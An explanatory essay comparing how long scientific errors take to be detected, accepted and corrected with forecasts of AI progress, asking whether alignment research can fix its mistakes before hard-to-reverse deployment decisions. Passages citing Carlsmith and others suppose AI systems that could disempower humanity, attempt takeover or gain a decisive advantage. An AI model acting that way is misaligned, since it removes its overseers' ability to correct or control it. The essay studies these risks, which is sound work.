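# Error-correction lags in science and the time available to AI alignment

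## What does it mean to compare error-correction lags with AI timelines?

An error-correction lag is the time from when an error enters a scientific field to when the field abandons it. An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do most of an AI researcher's job. The comparison matters for AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers hold many beliefs about how AI systems learn and which tests would expose a dangerous one. Some of those beliefs are probably false, as in any young field. If such a field usually takes decades to drop a false belief, and companies build very capable systems within years, the companies may act on the belief before anyone corrects it.

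How worrying this is depends on whether the self-correction thesis is true, that is, whether science, working normally, finds and removes its errors soon enough. The thesis is old, but its best-known defenders claimed only that science removes its errors eventually.

### Where the self-correction thesis comes from

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the idea its classic form, although Laudan's *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* places him within a wider nineteenth-century tradition of writing about method. Peirce's example in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) was the speed of light. Some investigators measure it from the eclipses of Jupiter's satellites and others by laboratory methods. Their figures may disagree at first, but they converge as each investigator improves the method. Peirce thought all research goes this way, and defined truth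 as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to" by everyone who investigates.

Peirce justified induction, the testing of general claims against experience, on the same ground. He held that a conclusion may be wrong at any stage, but that further use of the same method must correct it. In *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, Mayo (2005) defends this view against a long line of critics, but only for methods that test claims severely. A claim passes a severe test when it fits the results and the test would very probably have exposed an error if there were one. Peirce gave the name "pooh-pooh argument" to the weaker practice of keeping a claim because nobody has shown it to be false. Mayo notes that such a belief may still be corrected, but abruptly.

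The sociologist Robert Merton added an account of the people who use the methods Peirce described. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes four norms that scientists hold one another to. They judge claims by impersonal criteria, treat findings as common property, answer to their peers for their conduct, and practise organised scepticism, which means suspending judgement and examining every belief by the standards of evidence and logic. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He suggested that fraud seemed rare in science because fellow experts could verify results and so subjected one another to "rigorous policing", an explanation that holds only to the extent that experts can check the results.

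Later work has put more conditions on the thesis. *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?* (Romero, 2016) simulated scientific communities that repeat experiments and pool the results. Whether the same statistical methods led to the right answer depended on how the community was organised. *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (Ioannidis, 2012) argued that correction does not happen by default, and that where nobody tries to replicate findings, false ones circulate unchallenged. Scientific journals had expressed doubts earlier. *The Shifting 'Self' of Science's Self-Governing Capacity* (Felt and Frantz, 2025) studied 898 articles on misconduct and research integrity that *Science* and *Nature* published between 1980 and 2019. It quotes *Nature* in 1986 as saying that it was no longer enough to reassure people that mistakes would come out "sooner rather than later".

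### A guarantee without a date

Even if every condition holds, "in the long run" does not specify a date. Peirce acknowledged in 1878 that human perversity could postpone agreement indefinitely, and that an arbitrary belief could stay universal for as long as the human race lasts, leaving some later species of investigators to find the truth. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in 1945 that norms for the long run do not help people who need norms for the short run.

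Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, shows with a toy problem how deep the difficulty goes. An observer examines ravens one at a time and wants to know whether all ravens are black. The observer assumes that if a nonblack raven exists, it will turn up sooner or later. Two kinds of guarantee are on offer:

- Uniform convergence: there is a number *n* such that, in every possible world, the method gives the right answer after *n* or more observations.
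- Pointwise convergence: in every possible world there is a number *n* such that the method gives the right answer after *n* or more observations.

The definitions differ only in the order of "there is" and "every", but of the two guarantees, only the uniform one lets the observer set a date by which the method will be right. No method can achieve uniform convergence in the raven problem. Suppose a method were guaranteed to give the right answer after 1,000 ravens. In one possible world all ravens are black, and in another the first 1,000 are black and the next is white. After 1,000 birds the observer has seen the same thing in both worlds, so the method must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. The same reasoning applies to any other number. Peirce's guarantee is pointwise. A method that answers "all ravens are black" until the observer sees one that isn't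 satisfies it, but nobody can say in advance how long the observer will have to look.

Followers of Peirce answer Carnap by adding a requirement of stability, which is that once a method has reached the truth, its answer should never change. In the raven problem, this rules out guessing that a nonblack raven exists after seeing only black ones, so a long-run standard does yield advice for today. But it doesn't give a date by which the method will reach the truth, and the observer gets no signal when it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) borrows a phrase from William James to make this point, saying that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

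An observer who knows more can set a date by which the question will be settled. If any nonblack raven were certain to appear among the first 1,000 observed, 1,000 observations would settle whether all ravens are black. So whether a field corrects itself *in time* depends on how soon its errors become apparent and how soon people respond, and we can learn this only from evidence about actual fields.

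### The three parts of a lag

An invented case helps show what such evidence has to measure. In 1990 a laboratory tests a new coating in salt water and reports that it will protect buried steel water pipes for fifty years. The claim is wrong because, in real soil, bacteria get under the coating and the steel corrodes.

For twelve years nobody has good reason to doubt it. Then in 2002 an engineer digs up a stretch of pipe for another purpose and finds deep pits in the metal. Those twelve years are the detection lag, the time from when an error enters a field to the first sound evidence against it.

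Most corrosion specialists blame the workers who laid that pipe. Two more excavations uncover the same pits, and by 2009 most specialists have abandoned the claim. The acceptance lag, the time from the first sound evidence until most specialists abandon the error, is seven years.

City engineers do not read corrosion journals. Their manuals go on recommending the coating, and review articles go on citing the 1990 result, until 2024. That makes a spread lag of fifteen years, from the specialists' abandonment of the error to its disappearance from practice, reviews and citations. The whole error-correction lag is the sum:

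12 (detection) + 7 (acceptance) + 15 (spread) = 34 years.

The split matters because each part has its own causes and remedies. Routine excavations could have shortened the twelve years before 2002 but would have done little about the manuals. The relevant lag also depends on the city. One with a corrosion specialist on staff stops buying the coating around 2009, while one that relies on the manual continues until 2024.

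### Weak feedback and the decision deadline

The pipe error lasted so long partly because of weak feedback, which means that a wrong belief seldom produces a clear, prompt failure that can be traced to it. A slow underground leak begins years after the pipe is laid and is easy to miss, and when a main finally bursts, frost or heavy traffic may get the blame. If a figure for the strength of scaffolding boards were wrong, by contrast, a board would snap the same week and everybody on the site would know why. Under weak feedback, a decade without noticeable failures is little evidence that a belief is correct because, as Mayo argues, the absence of such failures counts as evidence only if an error would probably have caused some.

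Suppose a city council must sign a contract in 2005 to lay 300 kilometres of pipe under its streets, and that replacing the pipe later would cost more than laying it. The engineer's evidence dates from 2002, but most specialists will not accept it until 2009, so the council buys the wrong pipe. Science does correct the error, as Peirce would have expected, but too late to help the council.

In AI, the decision deadline is the date by which an error must be corrected to change a training or deployment decision that is hard to reverse. A decision-relevant error is one on which such a decision rests. Plenty of mistakes are not decision-relevant, and they can last for a century without harming anyone. For those that are, the arithmetic is simple. An error that enters the field in year *e*, with detection, acceptance and spread lags *D*, *A* and *S*, is gone in time if

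*e* + *D* + *A* + *S* ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the decision deadline. If the people deciding follow the specialists directly, *S* drops out. The entry date matters as much as the lags do. A claim from ten years before the deadline has ten years in which to fail, and a claim from the final year has one, however well the field has dealt with its older mistakes.

Some AI decisions might be hard to reverse. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) examines the most extreme case. At some point developers may build a system that could disempower humanity if it tried, and from then on safety depends on what the system chooses to do. Developers could not learn from a failure at that point, and Carlsmith adds that they might not know they had reached it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute,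 considers a less extreme case, in which each generation of AI agents helps to produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. If developers accept a mistaken assessment early on, every later assessment may build on it.

### The mismatch argument

With these terms in place, the worry becomes a short argument.

1. Errors in fields with weak feedback often last for decades.
2. Alignment has weak feedback on the questions that matter most.
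3. Within years, developers may face decisions that are hard to reverse and that rest on answers to those questions.
4. So ordinary correction may arrive too late.

The closest published argument to the mismatch argument is from Bowkis and colleagues. They argue that in most domains repeated trials correct errors of judgement, but that alignment "lacks the safe feedback loops" for this. They are mainly concerned with research carried out by AI agents. Unlike the mismatch argument, which compares two lengths of time, theirs does not need a claim about decades.

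The claim about decades is historical, so a record of past errors can test it. Short lags in fields with weak feedback would count against it, as would a clear trend towards faster correction. Well-known errors are often well known because they lasted, so a list of them will make correction look slower than it is. Errors that nobody has found yet create the opposite bias, because they are missing from any list.

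The premise about alignment is that researchers cannot safely observe the outcome they care about. Bowkis and colleagues contrast alignment with research on making AI more capable, where a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. The corresponding test for alignment would be to release a powerful system into a dangerous situation and see whether it takes harmful actions, which nobody can do safely. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge what the proxies imply about the real system, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this human judgement to be systematically flawed. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* draws the same contrast with normal science and engineering, since developers of superintelligent AI (AI far more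 able than people) cannot test their solutions in advance.

This is probably the most disputed of the premises, and it does not hold across the whole field. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), says that much alignment work resembles normal science, with experiments that can fail visibly, while conceptual work is much harder to evaluate. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is an example of the experimental kind. It covers ten alignment failures that researchers can score with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, so an ineffective method quickly gets a poor score. The paper acknowledges that these scores are only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and that its experiments did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science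 team, goes further in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, arguing that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Carlsmith's 2024 essay also notes that people learn from failures short of catastrophe, including any failed takeover attempts they catch, and that they sometimes get a hard thing right the first time. The moon landing, for example, worked because engineers had practised under similar conditions with less at stake. The strongest evidence against this premise would be proof that proxy scores predict how later, stronger systems behave in deployment, and success on the proxies alone would be much weaker evidence.

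The premise about decisions forecasts both when they will be made and that they will be hard to reverse. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models able to automate much of AI research were plausibly a couple of years away. Slower progress or an agreement among developers to wait would weaken the forecast about timing. The forecast about reversibility would weaken if developers could withdraw a faulty system before it did lasting harm. The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, whom Transformer also quotes, expects that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because building one takes so much capital. Carlsmith thinks it is possible to keep any single system from gaining such an advantage, but harder to keep a group of systems from gaining it together. Reversibility can matter more than the date, because a company that can undo its mistakes has more than one deadline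 and may recover from missing one.

Even if all three premises are granted, it follows only that correction *may* come too late. The argument depends on alignment behaving like older fields with weak feedback, but a small field whose members read one another's work within days might have shorter acceptance and spread lags than medicine or engineering. It also depends on alignment researchers holding, now or later, a mistaken belief that affects decisions. Carlsmith gives the example of sipping from a newly bought bottle of water. The drinker could not learn from the mistake if the water were poisoned, but drinks anyway because poison is so unlikely. Developers could likewise proceed if they had equally good grounds for their beliefs about alignment, but such grounds are hard to get when feedback is weak.

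## How long have scientific errors lasted?

Nobody keeps a register of when scientific errors entered their fields and when they were abandoned, so researchers have timed events that leave dated records, such as retraction notices, citations, textbook recommendations and Wikipedia edits. Each type of record covers only part of an error-correction lag, so a figure means little until we know which part it covers. The figures range from weeks to more than a century.

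### From publication to retraction

A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The time from publication to retraction includes the detection lag and the time authors, universities and editors take to investigate and agree. It only roughly matches detection plus acceptance, because specialists may stop believing a paper long before the journal retracts it, or keep believing it afterwards.

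*Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) traced the histories of 4,159 retracted articles found in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. Retraction took a median of 2 years and a mean of 3.9, with a range from 0 to 26. Journals withdrew about a quarter of the papers in the year after publication. The mean is almost twice the median because a minority of papers lasted very long before retraction. Those papers matter most to anyone with a deadline, and the median is a poor guide to the chance that a given error will last ten years.

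Falsified results typically last about as long as other errors, even though somebody is hiding the problem. *Falsified papers in high-impact journals were slow to retract* (2008) covers 63 papers that 14 leading journals retracted over alleged falsification between 1980 and early 2006. The median time to retraction was 28 months. The suspect's rank made a much larger difference, with a median of 79 months where the allegations involved a senior researcher and 22 months where they involved a junior one. Nothing obvious marked these papers out beforehand. They drew about as many citations in their first year as matched papers from the same journals, and they did not differ in field, funding or number of authors.

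Retraction lags also vary widely by publisher. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) analysed 46,087 retractions and found that publishers' median lags ranged from weeks to years. Mass withdrawals probably explain some of the gap, because a single decision to retract a whole conference can determine a publisher's median. The engineering society IEEE retracted thousands of meeting abstracts in 2010 and 2011, and a single incident accounts for 98.3% of the 354 retractions by ACM, a computing society.

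Several smaller datasets give typical values close to those from PubMed. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) uses retracted articles first published between 2012 and 2021. *Retractions in Rheumatology* and *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* each cover one medical field, and *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026) covers retracted journal articles about AI.

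| Sample | Source | Typical time to retraction | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,159 PubMed papers | Kühberger and colleagues | median 2 years | 26 years |
| 15,461 articles from 2012–2021 | *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* | mean 2.5 years | 11.9 years |
| Rheumatology | *Retractions in Rheumatology* | median 18 months | 18.6 years |
| Nursing, 408 documents | *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* | mean 1.7 years | 15.8 years |
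| AI, 335 articles | Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan | median 1.5 years | 7.6 years |

These datasets differ on whether honest mistakes last longer than misconduct. In rheumatology, the median was 13 months for data errors and 18 for misconduct. In nursing, the average was 2.33 years for honest errors and 1.42 for misconduct, but the misconduct figure is low largely because journals withdrew 271 documents in 2023, 222 of which had come out only the year before.

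The rheumatology data show no significant change in the speed of correction. The median delay was 21 months in 2000–2009, 16 months in 2010–2019 and 17 months in 2020–2023, even though publication moved online and retractions became much more numerous. Data from one specialty can't settle whether correction is speeding up across science.

### From evidence to medical advice

Many scientific beliefs don't rest on a single paper, so a journal can't end them with a retraction. One of the clearest measurements of an acceptance lag for such beliefs comes from heart attack treatment. Rennie and Chalmers (2009), in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, describe how Antman and colleagues compared thirty years of expert advice with the trial results available at the time. For each treatment, Antman's group worked out when the combined trials could first have shown an effect.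 They then looked for the year when more than half of the experts writing reviews and textbook chapters recommended it, which is very nearly when an acceptance lag ends.

For thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve blood clots, the gap was 13 years, and even then experts recommended them only for specific indications. When Antman and colleagues published in 1992, seven years had passed since pooled trials established that the drugs reduced deaths by about 20%, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, 14 reviews still left the drugs out or treated them as experimental.

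The 13 years include time before anyone had done the calculation, when the experts could not have consulted it. For antiplatelet drugs, which stop clots from forming, the delay can be roughly split in two. The trials could have shown a benefit by 1976, the first pooled analysis appeared in 1980, and a majority of reviewers recommended routine use in 1986. So about four of the ten years passed before anyone published the combined result, and six more before most experts acted on it. In both examples, the experts were slow to adopt a treatment that worked. Abandoning one that doesn't work may take more or less time.

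*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) looked for medical reversals, meaning established practices that a randomised trial finds to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. It covered *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Of the 3,017 randomised trials in the review, 1,373 tested new practices and 1,644 tested established ones. The review identified 396 reversals, or 24% of the trials of established practices. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals, were inconclusive on 109 and did not exist for the other 78.

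The figure of 396 is a count of overturned practices and doesn't measure how long they lasted, but a few of the summaries that Herrera-Perez and colleagues chose as illustrations include dates. US regulators cleared an automated chest-compression device in 2002, and a trial found evidence against it in 2006. Regulators approved a steroid implant for inflammation inside the eye in 2005, and the contrary result appeared in 2017, after a trial had followed its patients for seven years. These gaps of 4 and 12 years are upper limits on the detection lags, because smaller studies may have raised sound doubts sooner. Herrera-Perez and colleagues picked the illustrations for their variety, so averaging the gaps would be misleading. The trial dates also don't show when doctors stopped using the treatments.

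### After the correction

An error that specialists have dropped can survive for years in other people's work. Kühberger and colleagues measured this by comparing citations of retracted papers with citations of other papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers averaged 4.85 citations a year. Afterwards they averaged 1.93, a drop of 60%. Over the same period, the comparison papers rose from 3.88 to 4.73. Some of the remaining citations of retracted papers must be warnings, although limited evidence suggests that well under 10% are negative.

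Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism received 642 citations in the twelve years before its full retraction in 2010 and 867 in the twelve years after. Many of the later citations probably come from articles about misinformation, so citation counts are a poor measure of how many people still believe a claim.

*Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) tracked support for contradicted claims in the papers that cited them. Two large observational studies from 1993 had linked vitamin E supplements to a fall of roughly 40% in cardiovascular disease, but in January 2000 a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit. Tatsioni and colleagues rated a sample of papers citing either 1993 study as favourable, equivocal or unfavourable to vitamin E. The favourable share was 77% in 1997, 57% in 2001 and still 50% in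 2005, by which time a pooled analysis had linked high doses to a higher risk of death. They then did the same for two other claims.

| Claim | Most-cited source | Main contradicting trials | Citing papers still favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E prevents cardiovascular disease | 1993 | 2000 | 50% in 2005 |
| Beta-carotene prevents cancer | 1981 | 1994–1996 | 62.5% in 2006 |
| Estrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease | 1996 | 2004 | 61.7% in 2006 |

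The dates imply detection lags of at most about 7 years for vitamin E, 13 for beta-carotene and 8 for estrogen. The percentages concern spread. Tatsioni and colleagues point out that papers citing the original studies are more likely than others to defend them, so the percentages do not mean that half of all cardiologists still believed in vitamin E in 2005, when practice guidelines no longer recommended it. Many researchers had stopped citing the work. By 2006 citations to the two vitamin E papers had fallen to 20% of their peak, while articles from the same journal and year had kept 55% of their 1997 level.

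Even so, the beta-carotene case shows that a spread lag can exceed ten years. A decade after the last of the three big trials, most papers citing the original review still favoured the supplement without discussing the contrary evidence. We don't know how much longer the claim lasted, because the sample ends in 2006.

When an error is still uncorrected at the end of a study, the observation is called censored, and discarding such observations makes correction look faster than it is. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) included them by using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. They followed 762 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia, measuring the time from when a paper was both retracted and cited in an article until an editor removed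 the citation or put a warning in the text. Editors had dealt with 484 by October 2024, leaving 278. A citation that had stood uncorrected for three years counted as evidence that its lag was longer than three years, even though the full lag was unknown.

The estimated median time to correction was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years. It was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences (from only 60 citations), 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. The life sciences median was about twelve times the physical sciences median, on the same website and under the same rules. Warnings that a program called RetractionBot adds to the reference list do not count as corrections. The bot had flagged more than half of the citations at some point, so an attentive reader would often have learned of the retraction before the main text changed.

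The median time from publication to retraction for these papers was about 5.3 years, more than twice the figure for PubMed. One likely reason is that a paper that goes unretracted for longer has more time to get into an encyclopedia. The same would apply to textbooks and guidelines, so the errors with the most copies to correct may also be the ones that took longest to detect.

### The 45-year "half-life of truth"

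*Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) puts the half-life of truth in research on liver disease at 45 years, which looks like a direct answer to how long errors last. The researchers extracted the main conclusion from each of 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis published from 1945 to 1999, most of them in *The Lancet* and *Gastroenterology*. Six liver specialists, who did not know the date, journal or authors, judged whether each conclusion was still true, obsolete but not false, or false. After an update in 2009, 284 conclusions were rated true (60%), 90 obsolete (19%) and 100 false (21%). A survival analysis estimated that 85% of conclusions still held 20 years after publication and about half after 45.

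The half-life of truth measures how long conclusions stand, including the true ones, so it mixes the number of errors with their duration. Suppose a careless field publishes 100 conclusions, of which 60 are false, and discards each false one within two years. Its half-life is less than two years. Suppose a careful field also publishes 100 conclusions, but only 10 are false, and those last eighty years. It never reaches a half-life, because the other 90 conclusions still stand. The careful field scores far better even though it corrects its errors forty times more slowly.

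The figure also counts obsolete conclusions as failures. If a 1960 trial finds that a drug works better than no treatment, and a better drug replaces it in 1985, the 1960 finding is obsolete but was never wrong. In the liver research, 90 of the 190 failures were of this kind.

The failures were also difficult to date. The original analysis, which ran to 2000, treated failed conclusions as though they had lasted until the end of the study, so one published in 1950 and abandoned in 1960 would have counted as surviving for fifty years. After a critic objected, Poynard and colleagues estimated the year in which each conclusion became obsolete or false, and the half-life was still 45 years.

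The estimated half-life of 45 years calls for some caution, because the panel moved only three conclusions out of the "true" category between 2000 and 2009. If conclusions failed at a steady rate with that half-life, about 37 of the 285 then standing should have been moved. The rate may not be steady, but the procedure probably also kept the number low. The panel revised earlier verdicts instead of judging each conclusion afresh, and three of the five specialists had to agree to a change. The panel also moved one conclusion from obsolete to true and another from false to true, so some apparent corrections are themselves mistakes.

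Someone could use the same material to measure how long errors actually lasted, by taking only the 100 false conclusions and timing each one from publication to the year liver specialists gave it up.

### Errors that lasted for decades

Historians can date errors that never appear in retraction databases. Douglas Allchin, a philosopher and historian of science, collects such cases and uses them in *Correcting the "Self-Correcting" Mythos of Science* (2015) to argue that science has no built-in mechanism for finding its mistakes.

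In the 1920s, prominent cell biologists decided that humans have 48 chromosomes. Biologists took 33 years to correct the number to 46, a long time for what looks like a matter of counting. The 33 years include both the time to detect the error and the time to accept the correction.

The error about the viceroy butterfly lasted much longer, for more than 120 years. In 1869 Benjamin Walsh and Charles Riley presented the viceroy as an edible species that birds avoid because it looks like the monarch, which tastes bad. The pair became the textbook example of this kind of mimicry. Nobody ran the obvious tests until the early 1990s, when both butterflies turned out to be distasteful. Each benefits from the other's warning colours, which is a different kind of mimicry. On this account, almost all of the delay was detection lag, since specialists had no strong reason to doubt the story before the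 tests.

Physicists based at least four other quantities on a wrong value for the viscosity of air before anyone detected the error. Robert Millikan used the value to work out the charge of the electron from the movement of oil drops. Other physicists used his figure for the charge to calculate the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. They used that number in calculating the spacing of atoms in a salt crystal, and used the spacing to calculate the wavelength of X-rays. In the 1920s a graduate student named Bächlin measured X-ray wavelengths with a salt crystal, found that his results disagreed with those from other methods, and traced the discrepancy to the viscosity value. The error lasted more than a decade according to Allchin (2015), and 15 years according to *Three nobel prizes later* (Allchin, 2024), which is short compared with his other cases.

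For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and spicy food. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium was responsible, but practising physicians widely dismissed the idea even after there was evidence for it. Doctors went on prescribing antacids into the 1990s. Allchin estimates that the error lasted more than six decades, which includes some acceptance lag and spread lag as well as a long period when hardly anyone looked for another cause.

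Some errors have lasted even longer. According to the publisher's account of Allchin's *Toward a Philosophy of Error in Science* (2026), Newton's formula for the speed of sound was faulty, and the greatest physicists could not correct it for over a hundred years. The 2015 article cites the theory that health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids, a theory that guided Western medicine from the fourth century BCE to the mid-nineteenth century.

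How long an error lasts is a poor guide to the harm it does. A mistake about butterflies can stay in textbooks for a century and do almost no harm. Scientific American's *When Scientists Don't Correct Errors, Misinformation and Deadly Consequences Can Follow* describes a medical error that lasted about as long. In the early nineteenth century, doctors wrongly decided that many healthy infants had enlarged thymus glands, and that these could block the windpipe and kill. Later doctors irradiated thousands of children to shrink the glands. By the magazine's account, the resulting cancers caused over 10,000 deaths, and doctors did not recognise the mistake until the 1940s.

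### Who is missing from the figures

All these numbers describe errors that somebody found, which can make the average lag look much shorter than it is. Suppose a field makes 100 errors a year, and corrects half of them after 2 years and the other half after 20. A researcher who looks back over papers from the past ten years will find only the quick corrections and report an average lag of 2 years. The true average is 11 years, but the slow corrections haven't happened yet, so those papers still look sound.

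Real studies have this limitation to different degrees. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* covers 15,461 articles published from 2012 to 2021 and retractions up to 2024, so no lag in its sample could exceed about thirteen years. The longest is just under twelve. The PubMed sample reaches further back, and its longest lag is 26 years. If recent papers appear to be retracted faster, it is therefore necessary to check whether the slow retractions have had time to happen.

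Survival analysis does not account for errors that nobody has detected. Shi and colleagues could allow for the 278 uncorrected citations because they had a list of retracted papers and could see which citations remained. There is no equivalent list of undetected errors. In the liver research, any false conclusion that all six specialists still believed was recorded as true. Visible progress in a field offers little reassurance either, and *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* treats it as a weak argument for scientific credibility.

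Historical cases are biased in the opposite direction, toward errors that lasted. Allchin chose his examples to challenge the idea that science corrects itself, and an error that lasted 33 years makes a better example than one that lasted three weeks. His 2026 book does include the case of a loose cable that made neutrinos seem to travel faster than light, which physicists traced within months. But mistakes that a colleague spots the same day leave no historical record. The cases prove that errors can last for decades in serious sciences with able researchers, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many errors of similar importance disappeared quickly. Tatsioni and colleagues likewise picked prominent claims that trials had contradicted, and an obscure claim might have vanished sooner or never been tested in a trial.

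Retraction data cover many cases, but they mostly concern the faults of individual papers. Biologists changed the chromosome count without anyone having to retract a paper, and a journal would not normally withdraw an honest study merely because later evidence contradicted it. Many retractions also involve misconduct, which figured in 101 of the 105 rheumatology retractions in 2023. An editor who withdraws a paper for plagiarism or fake peer review may have no view on whether its findings are true.

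The retracted AI articles are an extreme case. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan collected 335 of them, and 82% of those with a known issue type came from special issues. Compromised peer review was the most common reason for retraction, and only one notice listed statistical errors as the sole reason. The sample also excludes conference papers, a major outlet for AI research. The median lag of 550 days mostly reflects how long journals took to discover that their review process had failed, so it offers almost no guidance on how long a mistaken belief about AI would last among researchers who held it in good faith.

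## Why are some errors corrected in months and others in decades?

Scientists tend to correct an error quickly when someone soon has a reason to test the claim and a failed test is hard to explain away. Most claims don't meet both conditions, and the obstacles differ for each of the three lags.

### Errors that lasted days or months

In 2011 the team running OPERA, a particle detector under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain, timed neutrinos sent from CERN, a physics laboratory about 730 kilometres away near Geneva. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team had spent months looking for a fault without finding one, so in September it announced the result and asked other physicists to examine it. By February 2012 it had found a badly connected optical cable in the timing system. In March a second detector in the same laboratory, ICARUS, measured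 neutrinos from CERN travelling at a speed consistent with that of light, and by June OPERA's corrected figure agreed.

The claim itself explains much of this speed. It contradicted relativity, one of the best-tested theories in physics, so few physicists believed it and there was almost no acceptance lag. It also rested on a single number that another team could measure with existing equipment. If the same loose cable had produced a slightly wrong figure that agreed with relativity, the error might have lasted for years, because nobody would have looked for it.

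OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts even sooner after their release. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 open problems. The next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it withdrew the three over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Checking a proof requires no laboratory or waiting, and a wrong sign leaves little room for dispute once someone points it out.

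Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results in the release came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A sign error can't pass this check, so the detection lag for that kind of mistake is zero. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, but this can be far less work than reading the proof. For example, the paper on the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines. Leech and colleagues also count 14 other manuscripts that needed repairs, and they consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

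Medicine has a slower version of the same contrast. Science Chronicle (2025) reports a comparison of retracted COVID-19 papers in which preprints (manuscripts posted before peer review) were retracted after a median of 29 days and journal articles after 139. Both were free to read from the day they appeared, so access doesn't explain the gap. Readers could post criticism beneath a preprint, and a preprint server probably has fewer steps to complete than a journal before retracting a paper.

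### Claims that have to work in a factory

Manufacturers have a strong reason to test a claim they plan to make money from. The social scientist Paul von Hippel gives an example in *When Does Science Self-Correct?* In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, one of Germany's most eminent chemists, announced that he had made ammonia using nitrogen from the air. Ammonia was needed to make artificial fertiliser and explosives, and Ostwald offered his process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks. BASF asked a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, to repeat it. Bosch got a couple of drops of ammonia and then nothing.

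Bosch eventually worked out that the iron Ostwald used as a catalyst sometimes contained a little iron nitride, which supplied the nitrogen in the ammonia. When the nitride ran out, the process stopped making ammonia. Ostwald blamed the failure on a "know-nothing chemist", but he could not make the process work at BASF either, and he withdrew his patent application. BASF's managers had known that criticism would annoy him, but they had to be blunt because a process that made no ammonia was worthless to them, however famous its inventor. Von Hippel explains the quick rejection of cold fusion in 1989 in the same way.

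A practical project tests only the claims it depends on, though, and only when it reaches them. Fritz Haber, whose own method of making ammonia succeeded nine years after Ostwald's announcement, later tried to extract gold from seawater to help pay Germany's war reparations. His laboratory developed a method that would have been profitable if a litre of seawater held 65 micrograms of gold, as an 1878 article suggested. Backers built him a laboratory in an ocean liner, and in 1923 he measured the gold at sea and found less than a ten-thousandth of what he expected. The published figure was by then 45 years old, and Haber had spent years on chemistry that depended on it without checking it first.

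Selling a product is a much weaker test of the science behind it than producing it. Justus von Liebig, a nineteenth-century chemist, promoted a meat extract using ideas about meat and protein that had little evidence. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026), the product remained a commercial success, and the association between meat, protein and strength still shapes what people eat more than a century later. BASF could see that its vessel contained no ammonia, but someone who felt no stronger after eating meat extract could attribute that to many things other than the extract.

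The same difficulty limits how far practical use can correct errors in psychology and economics. A chemist has to specify the temperature, the pressure and the catalyst. If a second chemist follows the instructions and gets a different result, one of them has made a mistake. But when a school programme fails, its designers can blame the teachers, the neighbourhood or the timing, and they may be right. Von Hippel thinks this is why many social scientists tolerate contradictory findings for so long. For instance, education researchers have published evidence that the achievement gap between rich and poor children has grown for fifty years, and also evidence that it has barely changed.

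Most claims are never put to use in a factory or a school, and many never face a determined critic. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) describes a class of findings that are too unimportant for anyone to bother disputing but quirky enough for newspapers to report, such as the claim that holding a "power pose" changes how people behave. Literatures can grow around these findings and last for years or decades, until somebody runs a careful replication or finds a fatal statistical flaw.

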